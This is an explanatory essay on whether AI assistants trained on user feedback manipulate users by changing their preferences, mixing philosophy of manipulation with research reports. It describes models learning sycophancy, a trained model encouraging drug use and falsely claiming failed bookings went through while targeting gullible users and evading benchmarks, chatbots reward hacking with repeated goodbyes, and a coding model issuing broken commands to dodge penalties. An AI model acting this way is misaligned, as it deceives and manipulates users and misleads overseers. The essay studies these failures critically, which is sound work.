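# Whether AI assistants that shape user preferences manipulate their users

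## What manipulation means and why AI assistants raise the question

Manipulation is a way of influencing what another person chooses. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons, and from coercion, which works by taking options away. Most people who use the word mean it as a criticism. AI assistants such as ChatGPT are programs that converse in ordinary language and help users with many kinds of requests. They raise the question of manipulation because companies train them partly on how people respond to them, and this training can produce an assistant that changes what its users want, often without anyone intending it. People disagree about whether to call this manipulation, and much of the disagreement predates the technology, since philosophers have never agreed on how to define manipulation between people.

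In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle notes that until recently philosophers seldom studied everyday manipulation for its own sake. It came up mostly in medical ethics, as one of the things that can undermine a patient's consent. The free will literature uses the same word for more drastic interventions, such as brainwashing or direct interference with the brain. For the debate about AI assistants, the everyday manipulation common among friends, relatives and salespeople is a more useful comparison than these drastic cases.

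### Persuasion, coercion, nudging and manipulation

Suppose a woman wants her partner to clean the house. She could point out that the dust is setting off his asthma. This is rational persuasion, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines as offering someone reasons they can think about and evaluate. She could also take his car keys on a workday morning and keep them until he has cleaned the kitchen. This is coercion, because she has cut down his options until only one makes sense. In both cases, he knows what she is doing because she hides nothing from him.

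Or she could leave the vacuum cleaner in the hallway, where he will see it when he comes in. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call this a "nudge", which means deliberately changing the setting in which someone makes a decision, without forcing anything on them. Finally, she could falsely tell him that his mother is coming to visit. He then cleans the house for what seems to him a good reason. Susser and colleagues use this lie as an example of manipulation.

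Plenty of manipulation involves no lie, though. Noggle's survey opens with the example of Irving, who has run out of reasons to give Tonya and turns to other means. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, sulk until she gives in, or get her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Most people would call at least some of these tactics manipulative, and several are done quite openly.

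The boundary is hardest to draw with nudges. A nutrition label seems fine to almost everyone. But a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level is counting on customers not to think about shelf height, and a surgeon who says an operation has a 90% survival rate will probably get more patients to agree than one who says it has a 10% fatality rate. One defence of such nudges is that there is no neutral option, since something has to go at eye level and the surgeon has to mention one number first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey gives a good reply. On a packed subway car where everyone bumps into everyone, Jones deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse him.

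The reply also applies to AI assistants. An assistant asked about a family quarrel has to open with something, whether sympathy, a question or a suggestion, and each of these will influence the user a little. The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't make all influence acceptable. But Jones bumped his rival on purpose, so the subway case doesn't show how to judge influence that nobody intended.

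Whether something is manipulative is also a separate question from whether it is wrong. Susser and colleagues think the cafeteria layout is plausibly manipulative but may still be worth it. Noggle imagines Irving using a manipulative tactic to stop Tonya from going back to an abusive partner she has already decided to leave, and many people would forgive Irving. So a finding that an assistant manipulates its users would count against the assistant, but it would not settle whether the manipulation is wrong.

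### Three families of theory

Noggle sorts accounts of what lies, guilt trips and sulking have in common into three rough families. On the first, manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Taken literally, this excludes all of Irving's tactics, because Tonya is still deliberating while he nags her, but if any non-rational influence counts, so does dressing up for a job interview. The second family treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt or unwarranted suspicion. Iago's treatment of Othello is the standard case. Nagging and peer pressure need not trick anyone, so they fit better in the third family, which treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, like that on a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be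 upset otherwise. However, few philosophers claim that all manipulation is pressure, and this account does little to explain why Iago's conduct is manipulative.

Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but this leaves unexplained why one word covers both. Others, including Felicia Ackerman, doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) take a practical approach, breaking manipulation into four components (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and asking how one could measure each in an AI system. This is less satisfying than a definition, but it lets us say exactly which component is in doubt in a given case.

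### What it is to change a preference

The woman with the dusty house wanted her partner to do one particular thing. The worry about assistants is broader, because it concerns what people go on wanting afterwards. In philosophy and economics, a preference is a comparison someone makes between two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) puts it in the form "agent A prefers X to Y". A preference concerns what is better from that person's point of view, so two people can have opposite preferences without either being mistaken about any fact.

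Preferences can change because beliefs change or because tastes do. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities will probably stop if she no longer believes this. Someone who tires of her usual mustard and starts to prefer another brand has not necessarily changed her mind about any fact. An observer who saw only their purchases would see both people switch brands.

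The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a simple model of the toothpaste kind of change. Let $u(w)$ be the value that a person places on a complete way the world might be, $w$. The value of an option $X$, written $U(X)$, is the average of $u(w)$ over all the worlds in which $X$ is true, weighted by how probable the person thinks they are. If she then learns that some claim $A$ is true, her new value for $X$ is her old value for $X$ and $A$ together:

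$$U_A(X) = U(A \cap X)$$

For instance, say a week in Florida is worth 10 to her in good weather and −10 in a hurricane, and staying at home is worth 0. If she puts the chance of a hurricane at 10%, the trip is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$, and she prefers to go. If she then learns that a hurricane is certain, the trip is worth −10 and she prefers to stay at home. Her preference has reversed, but $u$ has not changed, because she likes sunshine and dislikes hurricanes as much as before. Anyone who suspects that someone has misled her can check the forecast.

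In the mustard case there is no forecast to look up, because $u$ itself changed. Philosophers often explain this asymmetry by "direction of fit". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way the person believes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants it. A desire that doesn't match the world is therefore unsatisfied rather than mistaken. The idea goes back to David Hume, who held that desires lack any "representative quality", meaning that they are not copies of anything and so cannot be inaccurate copies.

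Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject the usual way of explaining this picture, and some philosophers hold that preferences are a kind of belief. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing involve only new information and leave underlying preferences unchanged. If they were right, every apparent change of taste would be a toothpaste case, and one could in principle check it. But children grow out of their favourite games, and it would be odd to say that they have corrected an error about the games. Even followers of Hume accept that preferences can be criticised for being inconsistent or for resting on a false belief. Other philosophers add that a person can want not to have a certain desire, as many smokers do.

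Changes in preferences are hard to police. A reviewer could read a year of someone's conversations with an assistant, find every factual claim correct, and still not know whether the person had come to want something different. This report uses "preference shaping" as a neutral term for any lasting change in what a user wants that comes from using a system, whether the change is good, bad or neither. For example, a language-learning app shapes a preference if it leaves someone with a taste for Italian films, which probably nobody would object to.

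### Assistants, recommenders and user feedback

An AI assistant is built around a model, a large network of adjustable numerical connections. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers make one. They first train the model on an enormous amount of material, much of it from the internet, to give it a broad base of information. Then they refine it, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people indicate which outputs they prefer and the training procedure makes similar outputs more likely. Developers add a chat interface, web access and filters to make a product like ChatGPT. After release, they often keep collecting user feedback and update the product in response. According to the report, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so even a small average change in what users want would affect many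 people.

A recommender system does a narrower job than an AI assistant. It picks what a person sees next, such as a video, post or product, from things other people have made. An assistant writes a new reply for the person who asked.

For both kinds of system, user feedback means signals such as ratings, clicks, return visits and time spent, which a company uses to train the system or to choose between versions of it. These signals record what people did but not why. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that a company has optimised to keep people watching. It might succeed by steering them into a very long video series, because people who have already watched ten hours tend to feel that they can't stop (the sunk cost fallacy). In the data, these viewers look the same as viewers who love the series.

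### Nadia and her sister

Nadia, an invented user, has quarrelled with her sister and asks an AI assistant about it every evening. The company that makes the assistant trained it on user approval. At first she mostly wants advice, such as whether to ring or write, or how to apologise for one thing without giving way on another. After three months she wants reassurance more than advice, and she asks the assistant before she asks her friends. No one at the company had heard of Nadia, and no one had set out to make users want more reassurance or consult their friends less.

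This is preference shaping by the definition above, since using the assistant changed what she wants. Whether it is manipulation depends on three further questions, and one answer can suggest manipulation while another does not.

The first question is what happened to her. She may have found out that her sister would not budge and sensibly concluded that more advice was pointless. In that case her preference changed the way the holidaymaker's did, and we can ask whether what she learned was true. She may instead have needed reassurance all along. Or she may have acquired a new taste that isn't based on anything she learned. Then it seems to matter whether she is glad to have it, which we don't yet know.

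A second question is how it happened. The replies may have given her good reasons to see things differently. Ninety evenings of sympathy may also have left her with a higher opinion of her own side of the quarrel than the facts support, which would matter to a trickery theorist even if no single reply contained a falsehood. Nobody nagged or threatened her. She read every reply, but a person can do that and still miss the drift from the first conversation to the last.

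*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short piece for general readers from Cardiff University, describes a hypothetical case close to Nadia's. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up serving extremist propaganda alongside advertisements for guns, because people who are horrified by the propaganda watch it just as long as people who like it. The engineer had no idea this would happen. If manipulation requires an intention, it is hard to find a manipulator here. But dropping that requirement also creates a problem, which the same piece illustrates with Daniel, who is three months sober and has left a relationship built on drinking. At dinner he notices a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk. The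 stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reasoning, but clearly has not manipulated him. Anyone who thinks Nadia's assistant did manipulate her needs to explain how it differs from the stranger.

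## How training on user feedback can change what users want

The stranger who made Daniel want a drink never finds out how Daniel reacted and would look the same at the next dinner whatever Daniel did. Nadia's assistant is different because the company records how she and other users respond and uses those records to change the assistant's future answers.

### The feedback loop

Suppose Nadia tells an AI assistant about a bad phone call with her sister, and the assistant replies. She might press the thumbs-up button, keep talking, or close the app and come back the next evening. The company turns her reaction into a number called the reward, say 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Training then adjusts the model so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The company releases the updated model, which replies to Nadia's next message.

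Reading the assistant's replies every evening may also have changed what Nadia hopes to hear. If so, her next ratings reflect wants that the previous round of feedback helped to form. In practice, a company pools feedback from a great many people, so Nadia's own ratings barely affect the model. The replies she reads depend mostly on what pleased other people in similar conversations.

Companies train on user reactions largely because of cost. LawZero's *Are you the customer, or the product?*, a piece for general readers from an AI safety nonprofit, points out that a company can collect thumbs-ups and return visits for almost nothing, while checking whether an answer was true or helped the user is slow and expensive. The number used in training therefore usually measures whether the user seemed happy.

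People easily overlook the step in which the user changes, because they tend to think of preferences as the cause of behaviour and not as its result. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that behaviour also shapes preferences, and that a preference often grows out of something a person was already doing. For instance, Nadia might ask for comfort on one especially bad evening, find it pleasant, and ask again. Franklin and colleagues use this point against the common defence that nudges affect only what people do and leave them free to want what they like. If behaviour forms preferences, anyone who changes people's behaviour is probably changing their preferences too.

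### Incentives and causal influence diagrams

The loop can let a system earn more reward by changing its users. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. An incentive in this sense is a feature of the training setup and implies nothing about what the system is thinking.

One way to find such incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram. This is a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what its training optimises, and structure nodes for everything else that matters in its environment. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from work by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which a recommender chooses posts to show to someone. At time 1 the user is in some state $s_1$, which covers their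 tastes, mood and beliefs. The recommender picks a post $a_1$ in light of that state and gets a reward $r_1$, such as a click. But the post also affects the user's state at time 2, and that state affects the next reward:

$$a_1 \rightarrow s_2 \rightarrow r_2$$

If the training counts only $r_1$, this path doesn't lead to any reward the system is trained on. If it counts the sum of $r_1$, $r_2$ and later rewards, the system can do better by choosing posts that put the user into a state in which they click easily. Researchers call this an "instrumental control incentive". The system has one for a variable $X$, here the user's state, when a path runs from its action to its reward through $X$, so that controlling $X$ is a means to more reward.

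A path of this kind doesn't show whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. The system has an incentive to change what its students believe, and it would be useless without that incentive. Someone also has to choose the diagram's nodes, and it is hard to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023, nobody had applied these diagrams to language models.

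A system can have an incentive to change its users without acting on it. The training data might be too sparse to reveal that changing users increases reward, training might stop too early, the model might be too small, or it might settle on a strategy that works fairly well and never find the better one. Showing that a system acts on the incentive requires looking at its behaviour. Ascribing "functional intent" to it also requires showing that the behaviour adapts so as to keep producing the same result.

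### Ten evenings with Nadia

A small calculation shows how the incentive can arise. Suppose that every evening the assistant can answer Nadia in one of two ways. A candid reply tells her, among other things, where her sister has a point, and earns an approval of 0.6 every time. A reassuring reply earns only 0.5 at first, because Nadia came for advice. But each reassuring reply makes her like the next one a little more, so that its approval rises by 0.1 each time until it reaches 0.9. These numbers are invented, and the totals look like this:

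| Number of sessions | Always candid | Always reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.8 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + (6 × 0.9) = 8.0 |

Candour earns more total approval over one session, the two strategies tie over three, and constant reassurance earns more over ten, by 8.0 to 6.0. So a training procedure that maximises total approval over ten sessions will favour reassurance because reassurance changes Nadia. The procedure doesn't have to represent this change or what the user wants. It needs only a record of which replies went with which totals. A program that tried both strategies and kept the one with the higher score would reach the same result.

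Training on one reply at a time does less to avoid the problem than one would expect. If Nadia gets two reassuring replies for some unrelated reason, a third will be rated 0.7, compared with 0.6 for a candid one, so even a system trained only to maximise that evening's rating would keep reassuring her. Pooling feedback has a similar effect. Across the ten evenings, reassuring replies average 0.8 and candid ones 0.6. If the company shuffles these ratings together and trains a model to predict them, the model will predict that people prefer reassurance, and new users will get it from their first evening, when they would still have preferred candour. Carroll and colleagues add that companies repeatedly retrain and adjust their systems, which can favour long-term strategies that raise profits even when each round of training optimises only for short-term results.

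The result depends on how far the assistant can change Nadia. If her approval of reassurance stopped rising at 0.6, candour would stay 0.1 ahead however many sessions we counted. Nothing else about the two kinds of reply affects the result. Suppose we replace the reassuring replies with Italian films, which she finds slow at first and then comes to love, and the candid ones with thrillers, which she already likes. The numbers could be the same, but few people would complain about a recommender that chose the Italian films. The calculation shows why a system might shape a preference, but not whether Nadia has any reason to object.

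### Learning a preference or changing it

In this example, the company would see a user's approval rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in five sessions, as it would hope to if the assistant were getting to know her. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, argue that when a system keeps learning from its users, it becomes impossible to know whether it is doing a very good job or has changed their preferences so that it appears to be. They distinguish three explanations for such a record: the system may have learned something about its users, the users may have changed or learned something themselves, or the system may have taught them to behave in whatever way maximises its objective.

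The problem is that the company tests the system on behaviour the system has already influenced. In Ashton and Franklin's example, a simple recommender shows popular items more often, so more people choose them, which makes them more popular still. People also tend to like things more as they see them more often. After a while the recommender predicts its users' choices very well, partly because it has narrowed them. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, a paper from later the same year, Ashton and Franklin (2022) write that such systems often change people's preferences by trying to learn them, and can improve their predictions by making people more predictable.

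Better statistics on the same data would not solve this. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that someone's behaviour cannot reveal both what they prefer and how rational they are without an assumption about how people ought to choose. For example, Nadia would type the same nightly requests for reassurance whether she wants reassurance and is good at getting it, or wants to make up with her sister and is bad at pursuing that because reassurance is easier to ask for.

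One could ask Nadia, but people don't always report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can affect the answer. Ashton and Franklin also mention an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, who secretly altered people's answers about their own views. Participants often changed their views to match the altered answers. So if an assistant told Nadia that she had always needed support more than advice, she might come to agree, and then say so in a survey. It would be better to ask her what she wanted before she first used the assistant, and to compare her afterwards with similar people who were randomly given a different version or none. Companies run randomised comparisons all the time, but they usually compare ratings and usage, the same measures that created the ambiguity.

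### Imitation and agreement in language models

Because a language model writes its own text, it can influence people in ways a recommender cannot, and it learns some of these ways before any user has rated anything. Developers first train it on text that includes novels, arguments and sales copy, which contain many examples of flattery, sulking and guilt trips. Carroll and colleagues note that a model can pick up manipulative behaviour just by imitating this text, and that such examples are hard to filter out because manipulation is often subtle. A model that produces a guilt trip in this way need not have any incentive to influence the reader. However, training on feedback makes some replies more common than others, and if a model already writes guilt trips, they can be among the replies that become more common.

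The other route runs through ratings that reward agreement. "Sycophancy" is the usual name for a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when this conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically why training on human preferences can make it worse. (RLHF is the standard abbreviation for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) People first compare pairs of replies, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which one they will prefer. If the raters lean towards replies that agree with the user, the reward model will usually score agreement higher too. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring replies without straying too far from where it started. In the idealised case, the probability of giving reply $y$ to message $x$ after this training is

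$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before training, $r$ is the score from the reward model, and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

For example, suppose Nadia says her sister deliberately left her off a family invitation, and that this is false. Before training, the assistant agrees with her half the time. Suppose also that raters slightly prefer agreement, so every reply that agrees with her scores 0.1 more than every reply that corrects her. With $\beta = 10$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, and the assistant then agrees 73% of the time. With $\beta = 30$, it agrees 95% of the time.

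In practice, scores vary among agreeing replies and among corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that when training favours high scores only weakly, its effect depends on whether agreeing replies score higher on average. When training favours high scores strongly, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can make the model agree more, even if corrections score higher on average. But if the original model is confident about the facts and almost never agrees with a false claim, training has very little agreement to amplify. In their computational experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

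This explains well why an assistant would agree with Nadia too much, but not why she would come to want that much agreement, since the analysis holds the raters' tastes fixed. The problem is also milder with paid raters than with users. The assistant usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge a reply, so training can only exploit weaknesses that raters share. When users give the feedback, the rater also wrote the message, and the assistant can learn a lot about them from it.

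### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training would exploit this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each batch of conversations, Williams and colleagues trained the model on the ones with especially good or bad ratings, and then repeated the process with the updated model. They used four kinds of conversation, each of which gave users some reason to reward bad behaviour:

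- In therapy-style conversations, users said that they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to a drug, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them.
- Users who wanted to book a ticket could not see that the booking tool had failed, and gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted it.
- Others were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and rated the rest of the conversation higher if they went ahead and enjoyed it.
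- In political conversations, users gave good ratings for agreement.

Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use and theft, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreeing with extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much worse.

Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with a more realistic population, in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. After training, the model gave harmful encouragement to users of this kind and behaved properly with the others. It distinguished them by cues in their background descriptions, such as signs that someone was gullible or depended on the chatbot, even when the descriptions didn't explicitly say they were gullible. The model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and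 toxicity as it had before training, so a company that looked only at averages would see no sign of the problem.

Two precautions did not work well. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, though it did improve the test scores. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more. But in the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking people out of travelling, which the filter did not remove because it looks like ordinary concern, for instance when the model asked if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

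Williams and colleagues also asked the trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never rewarded such reasoning. The researchers warn that what the model writes may not reflect how it arrives at its replies.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit weaknesses that some users already have, but it doesn't show that feedback training changes what people want. The users in the therapy conversations arrived with a harmful desire, and the model encouraged it. The undecided smokers are closer to Nadia's case, since the assistant's advice affected whether they went ahead, but Williams and colleagues concede that this setup was unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps,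 it became unstable and didn't produce much more harm. The experiment therefore doesn't test the slower process in the calculation about Nadia, where the assistant creates the weakness.

### Hearts from real users

Meta tried a gentler version of this training on real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used as feedback the hearts that people can add to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with users returning. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day messages that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

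Researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would earn a heart. They then trained three versions of a larger chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety: 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million messages for each.

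| Version | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is statistically solid, though it is only a rise from about 1 heart per 1,000 messages to 1.28. The moderate version's gain is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to nearly 19%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every message as independent, even though one person can send many.

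The last column shows an odd result. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages that contain "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot trained on hearts therefore began to say goodbye too often, and the aggressive version sometimes did so several times in a row to someone who was still typing. This is "reward hacking", in which a model learns to raise its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. LawZero's article warns about assistants that always ask one more question to keep people talking. Training on hearts had the opposite effect, so the direction of the change depends on which user reaction the company rewards.

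Apart from the goodbyes, the main change was that the chatbot became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, the kinds of conversation Nadia has. That is some reason to think that feedback influences an assistant most in conversations about people's personal lives. But Han and colleagues didn't measure what people wanted after weeks with the cheerful version, so we can't tell whether it gave them more of what they already liked or got them used to something new.

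Hearts can also influence a chatbot that isn't trained on them. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts when real people used each version. Han and colleagues suggest using this score, together with other checks, to block any release predicted to earn fewer hearts. A company that did this for years would be selecting for whatever earns hearts, even if it trained every version on something else.

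### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of feedback training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon found the updated model excessively flattering. More seriously, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges, it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first public statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million.

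OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour more agreeable replies. This account fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, but it isn't a controlled test of it, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

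OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI went with the users' favourable reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. Because it had used user feedback both to train the model and to check it, the check was unlikely to reveal that the feedback was misleading.

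OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people enjoy once and then find tiresome. But it would make Nadia's case worse if the company measured satisfaction by approval, because reassurance gets less approval over one session but more over ten. Carroll and colleagues had raised the same worry about recommenders, where companies were considering long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait. A company that counts approval over a longer period is still counting approval, and designs that try to measure something else need another source of information about what people want.

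### Learning from users while they work

Since then, some companies have made the loop much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor trains Composer, a model that writes and edits code. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, retrains the model, tests it and releases the result, all in about five hours. In a randomised comparison, edits by the version trained this way were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

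Reward hacking occurred here too. Cursor had been discarding cases in which Composer issued a broken command, so Composer could avoid a bad score on a hard task by issuing one, and training made it do so more often. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because Cursor didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems. They argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than with benchmarks, since people who are trying to get something done will notice, and that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This is fairly convincing for code, because programmers can see whether a program runs, and mostly wanted it to run before Composer existed. It is less convincing for Nadia, because if the assistant changes what she wants, the reward can still match her wants perfectly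 as they change.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a model on users' follow-up messages instead of buttons and ratings. A follow-up often shows that the last reply was wrong or ignored an instruction, and a model can learn from this in hindsight. Training on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, improved scores on standard tests of instruction-following without harming other abilities. The method needs no reward model or labels, so any company with a store of conversations could in principle use it. But it treats a user's reaction as evidence about the reply, which assumes that the user can judge the reply.

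*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested very small models that worked through simulated tasks by day and were retrained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well, in 127 runs lasting between two weeks and a year. In one set of tasks, simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database, so they did not know whether the assistant had done what they asked. A separate model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it picked out as successes were failures for which the customer had said thank you. In an online shopping task, where customers did know the outcome, one version of the system mistook polite resignation for approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training.

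These customers were simulated, and Kongsilp was studying changes in the models, not in the customers. But Nadia is in much the same position as the customer who can't see the database. She knows how a reply made her feel, but she can't know whether a different reply would have got her and her sister talking again.

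## Whether users want the desires they end up with

Nadia may never learn whether other replies would have ended the quarrel, but she can ask herself whether she is glad to want so much reassurance. If she wishes she could stop wanting it, the assistant seems to have worked against her, but if she likes the change, it is harder to say what she has lost. To use this as a criterion of manipulation, we need to know what it means for someone to want, or not want, one of their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gives the best-known account in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971).

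### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

A first-order desire, in Frankfurt's terms, is a desire to do or not to do something, such as smoke a cigarette or ring one's sister. People often have several that conflict. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act, not willpower. If Nadia wants both to ring her sister and to open the app, and she opens the app, her will at that moment is the desire to open the app.

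People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have other desires. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a psychologist who treats drug addicts thinks she would understand her patients better if she knew what their craving felt like, so she wants to want the drug, but she doesn't want to take it. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of teaching notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, uses this case to show that someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it.

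Someone who wants a particular desire to move them has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which Sider defines in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* as "a wanting that something be your will". A smoker who wants his desire to quit to override his desire for a cigarette has one, while the psychologist has none in favour of the drug. The difference between having a desire and being moved by it matters for AI assistants because few people would mind merely liking reassurance, but they might mind a great deal if that liking decided whether they made up with their sister.

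A second-order volition doesn't have to be high-minded. Someone could want their ambition to win out over their kindness. But Frankfurt thought such volitions are essential to being a person, and called a being without them a "wanton". In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) described how much effort people put into working out what they are really like and whether they can change it, and doubted that any other animal worries about this.

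Frankfurt used these ideas to explain free will. Freedom of action is roughly the freedom to do what one wants, and freedom of the will is, by analogy, the freedom to have the will one wants. Nobody stops Nadia from ringing her sister, so she has freedom of action. But if she wants to be moved by her wish to make up, and never is, she lacks freedom of the will.

One might object that both desires are Nadia's, so it is arbitrary to side with one of them. Terence Penelhum similarly held that everything in a person's mental life belongs to them. Frankfurt replied that this is true only in the crude sense in which every movement of someone's body is their movement. A twitch of my eyelid is mine in that sense, but unlike a wink, it isn't something I do. The comparison is helpful but leaves open what makes a desire more like a wink than a twitch. Scanlon, discussing this exchange, says that the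 inner sense of belonging Frankfurt was looking for has proved elusive.

### The volition test and two versions of Nadia

Frankfurt's essay concerns free will and what it is to be a person, and it does not offer a theory of manipulation. But one can build a criterion out of it, which I'll state as follows and call the volition test:

> An influence is manipulative if it makes someone act on a desire that she does not want to be moved by.

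The influence might create the desire, strengthen it until it outweighs the others, or weaken a competing desire. The person has to act on the desire, because if she resists it, her will is still as she wants it to be. This version of the test describes one way of being manipulative and allows for others. A stronger version adds that an influence is *not* manipulative if the person endorses the desire it leads her to act on. People rely on the stronger version when they defend an assistant by pointing out that its users are happy with how they have changed.

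Suppose first that Nadia regrets the change. Every afternoon she decides to ring her sister that evening, and she wants this desire to be the one she acts on. When evening comes, she instead opens the app and asks whether she was right to feel hurt. Afterwards she is annoyed with herself. If her months with the assistant made her desire for reassurance so strong, then by the volition test the assistant manipulated her.

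Suppose instead that Nadia does the same things every evening but approves of them. She has spent twenty years giving way to her sister, and she thinks it is time she listened to someone who takes her side. She wants her wish for reassurance to guide her. In this case, the test gives no reason to think that the assistant manipulated her, and the stronger version implies that it did not.

The test is attractive partly because it leaves the judgement to the user, so a company or a critic can't declare a new taste bad simply because they dislike it. Someone who comes to love Italian films, and is glad of it, has no complaint under this test. The test also doesn't depend on what the assistant intended, so it can be applied even if nobody intended anything.

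It also fits how some philosophers already describe online manipulation. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) discusses an example from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, a leaked Facebook strategy document in which the company claimed it could tell when young people felt stressed, anxious or like a failure. An advertiser could use this to reach them at those moments, hoping they would click out of insecurity. Brown takes such manipulation to work by exploiting first-order desires that people disown on reflection.

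### Why clicks are poor evidence of what people want to want

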